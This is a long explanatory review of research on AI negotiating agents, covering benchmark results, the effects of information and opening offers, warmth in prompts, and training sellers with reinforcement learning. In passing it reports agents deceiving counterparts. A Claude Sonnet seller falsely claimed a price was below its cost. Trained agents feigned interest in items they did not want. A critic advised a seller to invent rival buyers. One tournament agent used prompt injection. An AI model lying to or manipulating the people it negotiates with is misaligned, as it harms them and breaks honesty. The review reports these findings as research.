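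Since mirror play cannot show which model is better at claiming value, Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 negotiate against the weaker GPT-5-mini, with each model taking both roles. The table averages their reported profits over the two roles, before any cost of delay:

| Agents | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-mini | $716 | $716 | $1,432 |
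| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | $878 | $621 | $1,499 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | $767 | $767 | $1,534 |

Suppose both parties start with GPT-5-mini and one upgrades. Its profit rises by $162, while the other party's falls by $95. By the formula for splitting a gain, about $36 of the improvement comes from a larger surplus and $126 from a larger share of it, so upgrading creates some value but mostly takes it from the other party.

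If the other party then upgrades too, each ends up with $767, only $51 more than when neither had upgraded. All of that gain comes from creating value, and the first party loses the larger share it had while its opponent used the weaker model. These figures come from one pair of models made by one company, so the proportions could be quite different with other models.

Between companies, the pattern is harder to read. Liang and Xu paired the three flagships with each other, again in both roles:

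| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

Qwen3-Max did fairly well as a buyer but kept little of the surplus as a seller. Its reasoning showed that it made passive offers a little above cost, whereas Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus.

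Qwen3-Max also reduced the total surplus when it sold to other models. It produced 98.7 percent of the best surplus with a copy of itself, but only 91.9 percent when selling to GPT-5.2 and 94.0 percent when selling to Gemini 3 Pro. Mirror play therefore overstated how well it would create value with a different partner. However, its sales to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro closed in fewer than 2.5 rounds on average, while those models took more than four rounds to sell to Qwen3-Max. After accounting for delay, the pairs kept more of the surplus when Qwen3-Max was the seller.

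Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can affect who gets the surplus more than its capability does. They say this qualifies the finding of Anthropic's Project Deal, in which more capable agents got better terms when trading employees' belongings. But their experiment paired models from different companies only when both were flagships. It shows that flagship models can differ greatly in how they claim value, but it does not show how often a weaker model from one company would beat a stronger one from another.

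In one of Liang and Xu's robustness tests, which doubled the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $2,782 as a buyer and GPT-5.2 earned $2,059, allowing for failed and loss-making deals. Each buyer faced a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini may have earned more because its seller was weaker. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer does not necessarily earn more, but comparing the two models as buyers would require giving them the same seller.

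### What the 90 percent means

In the main experiment, patience affected how the surplus was divided more than model tier did. Buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus when they were impatient and the seller was patient, and 71 percent when the positions were reversed. Rational players would have given the buyer about 13 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second. On average, the models' splits favoured the patient side, as rational play would, but were closer to even.

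Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability mainly affects how much value is created, while patience mainly affects how it is divided. Model tier accounts for 66 percent of the explained variation in surplus and patience for 7 percent. For buyers' shares, patience accounts for 90 percent and tier for 8 percent.

Both sets of percentages describe only the variation explained by the experiment's four factors, which are patience, tier, the buyer's demand and who moves first. Together, these factors explain 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total variation. They explain 7 percent of the variation in surplus, so tier accounts for about 5 percent of the total variation in surplus.

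The calculation leaves out the models' provider, even though buyers' average shares in mirror play ranged from 40 percent for OpenAI's models to 70 percent for Alibaba's. It also excludes failed talks and loss-making deals, where the weakest models differed most from the others.

The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Discount factors ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, a very large difference in patience. If patience had affected shares half as much, it would have produced a quarter as much variation, and its part of the explained total would have dropped from 90 percent to about 68. It would have explained nothing if every agent had been equally patient, and the same goes for tier if every model had been a flagship. The 90 percent figure is specific to this design, so someone choosing an agent for a real negotiation cannot use it to decide how much the choice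 of model matters.

### Agents that win and agents that help

If users choose whichever agent earns them the most, the resulting mix of agents could be good or bad for users as a group. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by treating the choice of agent as a game. Agents negotiate over how to divide a set of items that they value differently, and their average results become the payoffs for choosing them. An equilibrium is a mix of agents in which no user could gain by switching.

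Among the OpenAI models, for example, GPT-5.2 earns more than GPT-5-mini against either opponent, $878 compared with $716 and $767 compared with $621. Two self-interested users would therefore both choose GPT-5.2, and that pairing also has the largest total. Self-interested choices don't always produce the largest total. In the disclosure game described earlier, an agent that concealed its priorities would win against any opponent, but two such agents would miss the logrolling trade.

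Smithline and colleagues compared nine language-model variants with simpler trained and rule-based agents. They evaluated the agents in equilibrium on how much a user could gain by switching agents, on joint welfare, and on whether either party would have preferred the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit, so the agents that were effective individually were also good for the pair. But a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models that might not have appeared in tests among the language models alone.

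*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* examines capability more directly, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. It measures capability by how much reasoning a model is allowed to do and by ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote. In the games, up to ten agents divide items, negotiate treaties or allocate a shared budget. More capable models increased joint efficiency but extracted more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

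That matches the result of upgrading one side from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, where the total rose but the weaker party still lost. Differences in capability caused less instability in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Allowing more reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results, so the benefit seems to come from other differences between the models.

An agent that gives too much away can also be bad for the group. For their three-player chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues calculated the allocation with the greatest total value that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. A planner who knew what each chip was worth to everyone could reach this allocation, but players who keep their values private generally cannot. Their shortfall is therefore not entirely due to a lack of skill, whereas most of the shortfall in the supply-contract game is.

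In the simplest version, with two colours of chip, GPT-4o captured 69 percent of the maximum and people captured 60. With four colours, both captured 54 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured only 37 to 42 percent across the versions. Having a model draft several offers and choose the best one made little difference.

GPT-4o's generous offers could hurt both the proposer and the group. Models sometimes proposed trades that left themselves worse off, in some cases giving five chips for one. Such a trade lowers the group's total if the proposer loses more than the recipient gains. The calculating programs in the study proposed and accepted only trades that benefited them, so every trade between them raised the total.

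Trading too readily can also use up chips that a player will need for a better offer. One player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next proposal would have been worth $2.00, but the player no longer had enough red chips to accept it. Qian and colleagues found that the language models often lost the chance to make better trades in this way. Some reluctance to agree can therefore help a group create value, much as it helped human pairs who cared about each other's results.

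### What the deal rate hides

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, make outcomes easier to explain by replacing one of the two bargaining models with a program. The program negotiates over a single price, and the researchers know its limit, its urgency and the rules it follows. In cases where a deal is possible, they split an agent's result into two factors:

share of surplus captured = deal rate × average share in completed deals

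In bargaining over one price, the deal rate measures value creation, and the share of the surplus an agent keeps in its deals measures value claiming. Suppose two agents each close 98 percent of these cases, but one keeps 30 percent of the surplus in its deals and the other keeps 70 percent. The first captures 29 percent of the available surplus and the second captures 69 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents in 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they got. When price is the only issue, models that already close most feasible deals have little value left to create, so further progress mainly means claiming a larger share of the surplus.

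Like PieArena, TERMS-Bench includes cases in which no worthwhile deal exists, and it counts any agreement in them as a mistake. Its website reports separate results for surplus, agreement, judging the opponent and obeying the rules, and gives no overall score, which might hide a weakness in one of them.

The program comes in six versions. Some react strongly to the agent's recent offers, while others act mostly on their own limit and urgency. Another version bargains hard and pressures the agent in its messages. The tone of the messages reflects the program's stance in some versions and reveals little in others. An agent that does well only when the tone is informative is probably relying on it too much.

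To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues replay the same cases with more information. In one replay, they give the agent the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, based on the offers and messages so far. In another, they reveal the traits themselves. They compare the results with those of the calculated best strategy against this program.

Suppose an agent averages $40 unaided, $50 when given the correct probabilities for its opponent's traits, and $55 when told the traits themselves, while the best strategy earns $60. The agent loses $10 by reading its opponent badly, $5 because even a perfect reading of the evidence leaves some uncertainty, and $5 by failing to use what it knows. Two agents with the same score could need different help, since one may lack information about its opponent and the other may have it but still make a poor offer.

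## Experiments on information, opening offers and instructions

Two models differ in so many ways that comparing their results seldom shows what caused a gain. Researchers can learn more by keeping the model the same and changing its information or instructions. In these experiments, exact information about the other side helped some models find better trades and led others to demand more. High opening prices moved value from buyers to sellers. Instructions to be friendly helped agents close deals, though usually on less favourable terms.

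### Telling an agent what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate the purchase of a car. Each side had its own private weights for the contract's ten terms, which included price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, the prompt gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. An agent with this list should find logrolling trades more easily because it has less to guess.

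Each score in the table runs from 0, the party's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

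Joint welfare was about 5 percent higher when both sides had the list, but only the buyer benefited. By the formula for splitting a gain, about 0.03 of the buyer's improvement came from a larger surplus and 0.05 from a larger share of it. In a second set of negotiations, the information also reduced the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053.

The most surprising result came when only the seller had the list. The buyer's score rose by 0.07, which is too much to be due to chance, and the seller's fell by 0.04, which could be. The seller's knowledge of the buyer's priorities seems to have helped the buyer.

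These averages appear to cover only completed deals. Each side's reservation value was its worst feasible contract, so any contract open to both was better than no deal, and every failed negotiation wasted surplus. If failed negotiations count as zero, joint welfare was about 0.87 when only the seller had the list and 0.95 when neither side did. The failure rates are noisy, though. When Cosentino and colleagues ran another 100 negotiations in which neither side had the list, only 5 percent failed.

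The sellers did understand what buyers wanted. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its opponent from its written reasoning, and the informed agents identified many of the other side's priorities early and correctly. To find out what the agents did with this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two measures:

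concession = total movement towards what the agent believes the other side wants, on the terms its reasoning mentions

own gain = average movement in the agent's favour on its own most important terms

Suppose a seller thinks the buyer wants a lower price and cuts the price by 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the whole permitted range. Its concession is 0.2. If the seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and leaves the down payment unchanged, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.1. If it also raises the down payment it asks for by 0.4, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.1, but its concession is still 0.2 because that measure doesn't count movements against the buyer's wishes.

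When the agents conceded, their own gain was typically near zero or negative, whereas a negotiator who trades well should usually have a positive one. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers mostly moved towards what they thought buyers wanted, while buyers mostly held back what they thought sellers wanted.

The own-gain measure counts a gain only if it is in the same offer as the concession, so it can miss good bargaining in which a negotiator concedes first and gets something back in the other side's reply. The final contracts suggest that this seldom happened. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice 63 to 91 percent of the time. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference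 of less than $1,000.

In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. If the agents had been logrolling well, sellers who cared a lot about price should have given up other terms to get a higher price.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade more deliberately. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term it would give up, a term it wanted in return, and a specific exchange. This made individual offers look more strategic but did not bring the final deals closer to efficiency. Among informed agents, the average distance from an efficient contract was 0.053 without this requirement and 0.058 with it. The failure rate rose from 13 to 20 percent, though the increase could be due to chance. In one transcript, both sides proposed sensible packages that were incompatible.

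The planning aid in PieArena gave better results with some models, at least in completed deals. This may be because it also used earlier offers and so helped agents plan over several rounds.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can model an opponent but cannot use the model strategically. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. They expected a strategic agent to push its opponent to the worst deal the opponent would accept, but a ranked list doesn't show what that deal is. A seller can use the list to decide what to offer the buyer, but not how much to demand in return.

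### Telling an agent what everything is worth

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings with exact values in ten recent models. In the main experiments, every party in a negotiation or market was a copy of the same model. In one experiment, two agents traded units of two goods. Each could see what the other owned, and each had plenty of the good the other preferred.

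For example, suppose A has three units of tea and B has three units of coffee, and each also has one unit of the other good. A values a unit of tea at 45 points and a unit of coffee at 55. B values tea at 95 and coffee at 5. Two possible trades are:

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teas for three coffees | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| One tea for three coffees | 120 | 80 | 200 |

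If A knows only that B prefers tea, an equal exchange is a natural proposal. If A knows the exact values, it can see that B would still gain from giving three coffees for one tea. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer "extractive" if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total, compared with the offer it replaces.

Exact values reduced the total gains of some models and increased those of others. GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2 to 88.4 percent. GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9 to 79.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent.

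The models that lost were already finding most of the available value. GPT-6 Sol found nearly all of it from rankings alone, so exact values mainly helped it claim more of that value. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from extraction, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percent of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by more than 22 percent.

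Exact values lowered total gains for GPT-6 Sol but raised them for GPT-6 Luna. The same contrast appeared between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and between Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.3. This fits the idea that a model first learns to find good trades and then gets better at exploiting them. Three pairs of models are too few to establish this, and the researchers ran all ten models at low reasoning effort, which may not affect every model equally.

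The stronger models also may not have wasted anything in the trading game. The one-for-three trade has a lower total, but like the hard bargain in the two-issue example, it is Pareto-efficient, because B has no coffee left to offer and A would lose by giving up more tea.

The losses in a second experiment were clearly wasteful. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price for a single item. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6 percent of the possible gains with rankings and 64.1 percent with exact values. Grok 4.7 captured 97.4 percent with rankings and 62.1 percent with exact values.

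The exact values barely affected which buyers and sellers the rules matched. But sellers asked for more above their costs, and most models' buyers offered further below their values. As a result, many pairs that could have gained from trading didn't trade. Nine of the ten models lost gains from trade this way, though Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than 2 percentage points. The losses were largest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, because each side had more to try to claim.

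These agents missed trades even though each knew the other's values in full, whereas bargaining theorists usually attribute missed trades to private information. Each agent had to commit to a price without seeing the other's, so their problem was closer to that of Schelling's two parties who bargain by letter.

In a third experiment, a buyer and seller took turns bargaining over one price, and every possible deal was worthwhile. Here exact values often led to more agreements but less equal ones. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent when the agents learned each other's limits instead of only that a deal was possible. Erdogan and colleagues rate each deal's balance as:

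balance = 4 × buyer's share × seller's share

An even split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. The average for Grok 4.7's completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly the score of a 96–4 split. The researchers count failed talks as zero and treat the overall change, from 0.71 to 0.17, as a decline in performance. However, the information increased the pair's total surplus because they stopped missing worthwhile deals, though they divided that surplus far less evenly.

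The side that made the first offer usually got the larger share of the surplus. With exact values, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7 percent of the surplus when they opened and 17.4 percent when the buyer did. When bargaining was limited to one offer and one reply, giving exact values only to the seller, who opened, raised the seller's gain for all ten models, whereas the informed sellers in the car experiment gained nothing. When the buyer made the only offer and the seller could only accept or refuse, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models.

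Erdogan and colleagues found at least two ways to get more benefit from detailed information:

- They made the trade more complicated. With ten goods instead of two, the agents had many more possible exchanges to consider, and exact values raised the total gains of nine models. GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum.
- They gave the information to a mediator. This was another copy of the model, with instructions to maximize the two sides' total gains, and both sides had to accept its proposal. With exact values it came close to the maximum. With less information it did worse than direct negotiation, where agents could learn about each other by talking.

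The mediator's instructions differed from the negotiators', so the second comparison cannot separate the effect of the mediator's goal from the effect of keeping the values private. But it does show that the models could use exact values to create value when they were not rewarded for claiming it.

Some losses came from simpler causes. In the price bargaining, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal, and in 11 of these cases it recommended refusing in its written explanation. In another negotiation, a Sonnet seller with a cost of $22.40 told the buyer that $25 was below its cost, after noting in its private reasoning that $25 would be profitable. It later refused $26, and both sides missed a deal that would have left them better off.

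### The first price and the concessions after it

Final prices in the car deals correlated with the first price, but that alone doesn't prove that the first price influenced them. A seller with a more valuable item may open higher and also sell for more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for example, the correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.911 when the buyer opened and weaker when the seller did. Only the buyer knows demand in that game, so its opening quantity may match the final one because it was a good choice from the start.

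Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for influence in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* by changing the sellers' instructions. The agents bargained over 161 items from real Craigslist listings. Some sellers were told to open above their target price, and some buyers were warned that the seller would do so. The products and target prices were the same in every condition.

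High opening offers from the seller raised the final price for all four models in the main experiment (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). The increase was 26 to 44 percent of the gap between the two sides' target prices. Warning the buyer reversed only about a sixth to a half of that increase. The higher price only transfers money from buyer to seller, and these figures don't show whether high openings also caused more talks to fail.

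Takenami and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ, as buyers, and found that high openings influenced them less than the other buyers. Barry and Friedman's more able students had no such advantage, so anchoring may be one area where greater ability helps AI negotiators protect their share but doesn't help people. But o1 and QwQ also differ from the other buyers in other ways, so their reasoning may not explain the result.

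Making the first offer can help a buyer too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that AI buyers paid less on average for a camera when they named the first price than when the seller did. Some smaller models then undermined their own position. GPT-4o-mini buyers, for example, sometimes followed an offer with a lower one, which would make it hard for a seller to tell what the buyer would accept.

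Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared the offers of four small OpenAI models with those of people in the same negotiation. The parties bargained over a house listed at $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, so there was $10,000 to divide. Each model played both sides 100 times.

People typically settled at $230,000, which split the surplus evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all of it. The prices for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500. Some of the AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, although they had been instructed not to. The failure was mostly the sellers', since the AI buyers habitually started at $225,000, the best price a buyer could get. Shah and colleagues instead describe the buyers' habit as a failure to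 infer the room for agreement.

The researchers also studied the timing of concessions by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b × tanh(a × round − c)

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Here b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, d is the centre of that range, a is the speed of the movement, and c sets when it happens. From a and the number of rounds, Shah and colleagues calculate a rigidity index:

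rigidity = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × number of rounds)

The last part of the formula is the fraction of the talks during which the offers change fastest. A score near 1 means a negotiator concedes in one short burst, and a score near 0 means it concedes steadily throughout.

Human buyers and sellers scored between 0.64 and 0.72, so they held firm for most of the talks and made concessions during about a third of them. The AI sellers were similar, at 0.56 to 0.74, but the AI buyers scored only 0.01 to 0.39. Steady concessions didn't hurt the AI buyers much, because they started at the seller's limit and usually didn't have to move far from it. A concession pattern is therefore hard to judge without knowing where the offers began.

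The models also responded little to bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied each side's BATNA and time pressure, which should change the price. GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 whether the buyer or the seller was in the stronger position, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in both cases. For GPT-4.1-mini, changing bargaining power moved the typical price by at most $3,800, while removing the description of the house and its neighbours lowered it by $5,000 to $8,800. An agent that cannot tell when it is in the stronger position will sometimes claim too little and sometimes hold out for a price it cannot get.

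Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. They tested four small models from one company, so their experiment offers little evidence about the larger and newer models that did well in PieArena.

### Begging, insults and warmth

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) used an early benchmark called NegotiationArena to show how much an agent's manner could affect its results. They had two copies of GPT-4 negotiate with each other and told one copy either to pretend to be desperate and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent.

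Pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by about 20 percent. Insults did not raise the average payoff in a game where the first player held $100 and had to agree with the second on how to split it, or both would get nothing. An insulting second player got the larger share in 82 percent of games that didn't end in a tie, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because talks collapsed more often, which destroyed surplus. A ranking by wins would still have put the insulting agent far ahead.

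GPT-4 was also easy to exploit because it tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers. In tests by Bianchi and colleagues, buyers who valued an item at about ten times its production cost answered the seller's opening price with a higher one 41 percent of the time. Current models are much more capable, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Researchers at MIT tested negotiating styles on a far larger scale. They invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then played each other in a tournament. One scenario was a distributive negotiation over the price of a chair. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, covered several issues and allowed trades between them. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

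In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran every agent on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their instructions, not the model's capability. They had another language model rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. They defined warmth as being friendly and sociable and showing an understanding of the other side's needs.

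Warm agents closed more deals in every scenario. In the multi-issue cases, they also created more value and earned more points. In completed deals alone, however, warm agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no clear effect on the value created. Warm agents therefore created more value mainly by avoiding impasses, and there was no sign that they found better trades. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they completed.

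MIT Sloan describes two sharply different agents. One, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Opponents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. The other, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it. Evidently an agent can be both warm and firm, as people were in the human experiments.

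The finding that warm agents get worse terms may partly reflect which deals they complete. Suppose a soft opponent gives 60 points to anyone, while a tough one gives 40 to a warm agent and walks away from a cold one. The warm agent averages 50 points per completed deal and the cold agent 60, although the cold agent never got better terms from the same opponent. If failed talks count as zero, the warm agent still averages 50, but the cold one averages 30. A fairer test of whether warmth leads to worse terms would compare the agents only on opponents with whom both reached a deal.

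The entrants also chose their own styles, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not randomly assign warmth to otherwise identical prompts, so people who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The correlation is still informative, because many entrants had expected ruthless agents to do best.

In the tournament, GPT-4o-mini often would not put up with the kind of hard bargaining that makes people angry, even though it had no money or pride at stake. It may have copied human reactions from its training data, or it may have taken an opponent's rigidity as a sign that no deal was possible. A newer model could behave differently. The winner of Bergemann and colleagues' tournament succeeded with extreme opening offers, but unlike a ruthless agent, it kept making concessions.

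The effect of warmth probably also depends on each side's alternatives to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. If so, an agent's manner would affect how much value it creates mainly in negotiations where both sides could reasonably walk away.

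Some of the best-performing instructions had little to do with warmth. One agent was especially good at claiming value because it used prompt injection, a type of attack on language models, but opposing agents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences of the tournament. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare before each negotiation. It privately worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted.

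NegoMate earned more points than any other agent in the multi-issue cases and was in the top few percent for value creation. Its opponents also gave it some of the highest ratings for satisfaction. It ran on the same small model as the other agents, GPT-4o-mini, so that model can create and claim much more value than it did with most entrants' instructions.

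## Training a model to bargain for its own side

Unlike instructions, which change how a model behaves in one negotiation, training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Designers of negotiating agents have nearly always rewarded the agent's own result. Agents trained this way usually get more for themselves, partly through better trades. But the largest models in the most detailed study gained mainly on terms such as price, and several agents that learned to push hard lost deals with unfamiliar opponents.

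### Early agents that learned to bluff

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side privately valued the items at a total of 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. One agent then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own points as the reward. The researchers also had the agent plan by simulating how the conversation might continue before it chose a message.

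| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score | Total | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 5.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 87.9% |
| Trained, with planning | Imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 94.4% |
| Imitator | Person | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| Trained, with planning | Person | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

The trained agent both created and claimed value against the imitator it had practised with, but against people its own score hardly changed and theirs fell by 1.6 points. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitator but much less well on people, who often chose no deal over giving in. Of the deals it did reach with people, 82 percent were Pareto-efficient, up from 66 percent. Planning without the extra training did better with people, raising the agent's score to 5.2 and leaving theirs at 5.4.

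The agents also learned to feign interest in items they didn't want. In one conversation with a person, an agent that valued only the two hats first asked for everything except the ball, including four books, and then gave up the books as if this were a concession. It got all 10 of its possible points, and the person got 6. The bluff didn't lower their combined score, since no other division had a higher total, but it may have kept the person from asking for one of the hats.

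In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play* (2023), Fu, Khot and colleagues got similar effects without retraining any model. Two language models haggled over a balloon, and a third, the critic, gave one player three suggestions for the next game. One critic advised the seller to mention other interested buyers, although the game had no other buyers.

Stronger models made better use of the advice. After one round of advice, GPT-4 buyers paid $3.00 less on average, while GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant buyers saved 50 cents or less. Over five rounds, sellers got higher prices but closed fewer deals. The agents bargained only over price, so the advice could help them claim a larger share but not make better trades across issues.

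### Four sellers with the same reward

Tabacof and Joglekar used a contract with several terms, so their sellers could learn either skill. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each contract had seven to ten terms of two kinds:

- Three to five were distributive. These were quantities such as price, on which the seller and buyer always wanted opposite things.
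- The rest were integrative. These were choices such as a car's interior, for which each party drew its favourite option at random, so the two might want the same one.

Each party also had private weights for how much every term mattered, so there was room for logrolling. The reward at the end of a negotiation was:

reward = seller's score (or −0.3 if there was no deal) − small penalties for badly formatted messages and long talks

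The formula doesn't include the buyer's score. During training, the seller tried each scenario eight times and became more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that went better than the others. It practiced against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. In the final test, each seller faced Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the same 1,152 negotiations.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained every model size at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model. The higher rate was three times the lower one, but training at that rate ran for about half as many steps. At the lower rate, the 2.3B seller's overall score hardly changed (0.422 to 0.424), while the 31B seller's rose from 0.542 to 0.620. At the higher rate, all four sizes improved, and the 4.5B seller gained the most, going from 0.429 to 0.518.

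The 12B seller trained at the higher rate scored 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. Its untrained version already scored 0.525, so training doesn't account for the whole lead. Still, a fairly small model can beat much more capable ones at getting a good result for its own side.

### Who paid for the sellers' gains

A party's score is a weighted sum over the terms, so any change in it splits exactly into a part from distributive terms and a part from integrative ones. The table shows the changes from each untrained model, using only scenarios in which both versions closed a deal. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero:

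| Seller | Seller's gain, distributive terms | Seller's gain, integrative terms | Change in buyer's score | Change in joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower learning rate** | | | | |
| 2.3B | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.011* |
| 4.5B | +0.006 | +0.018 | 0.000* | +0.024 |
| 12B | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008* |
| 31B | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005* |
| **Higher learning rate** | | | | |
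| 2.3B | +0.015 | +0.019 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5B | +0.037 | +0.051 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | +0.062 | +0.015 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | +0.065 | +0.015 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

The two larger sellers made 75 to 81 percent of their gains on distributive terms. The two smaller ones seem to have gained more on integrative terms, though the difference is clear only for the 4.5B seller at the lower rate.

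At the lower rate, the buyer's loss was 88 percent of the 12B seller's gain and 93 percent of the 31B seller's, and joint welfare barely changed. At the higher rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, and joint welfare rose. The two 31B sellers had almost the same score, 0.620 and 0.623, so the reward did not favour either, but the one trained at the higher rate left its buyers considerably better off.

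The distributive and integrative columns don't separate value claimed from value created. At the lower rate, the 31B seller gained 0.016 on integrative terms while its buyers lost 0.040, so the pair lost value on the terms meant for joint gains. On distributive terms, the seller gained 0.062 and buyers lost only about 0.032, so the pair gained value, which is possible because a change in price can matter more to one party than to the other. Sebenius's complaint about applying the two labels to issues instead of behaviour applies here too.

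The changes in both parties' total scores are a better guide. By the formula for splitting a gain, the 31B seller improved mostly by claiming a larger share of the joint score. Growth in the joint score accounts for only about 3 percent of the seller's improvement at the lower rate and about a quarter at the higher rate.

The untrained models show a similar mixture. In completed deals, the 31B model scored 0.111 more than the 4.5B model and its buyers scored 0.058 less, so the joint score was 0.053 higher. The two models kept about 41 percent of the joint score on average, so by the same formula the larger total accounts for about a fifth of the 31B model's advantage (0.022 of the 0.111). That is close to the result of upgrading one side from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 in the supply-contract game.

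Before training, the buyers scored higher than the seller in both cases, so some of their losses after training only narrowed the gap. For the 31B seller at the lower rate, the seller's score rose from 0.542 to 0.620 while the buyers' fell from 0.655 to 0.582.

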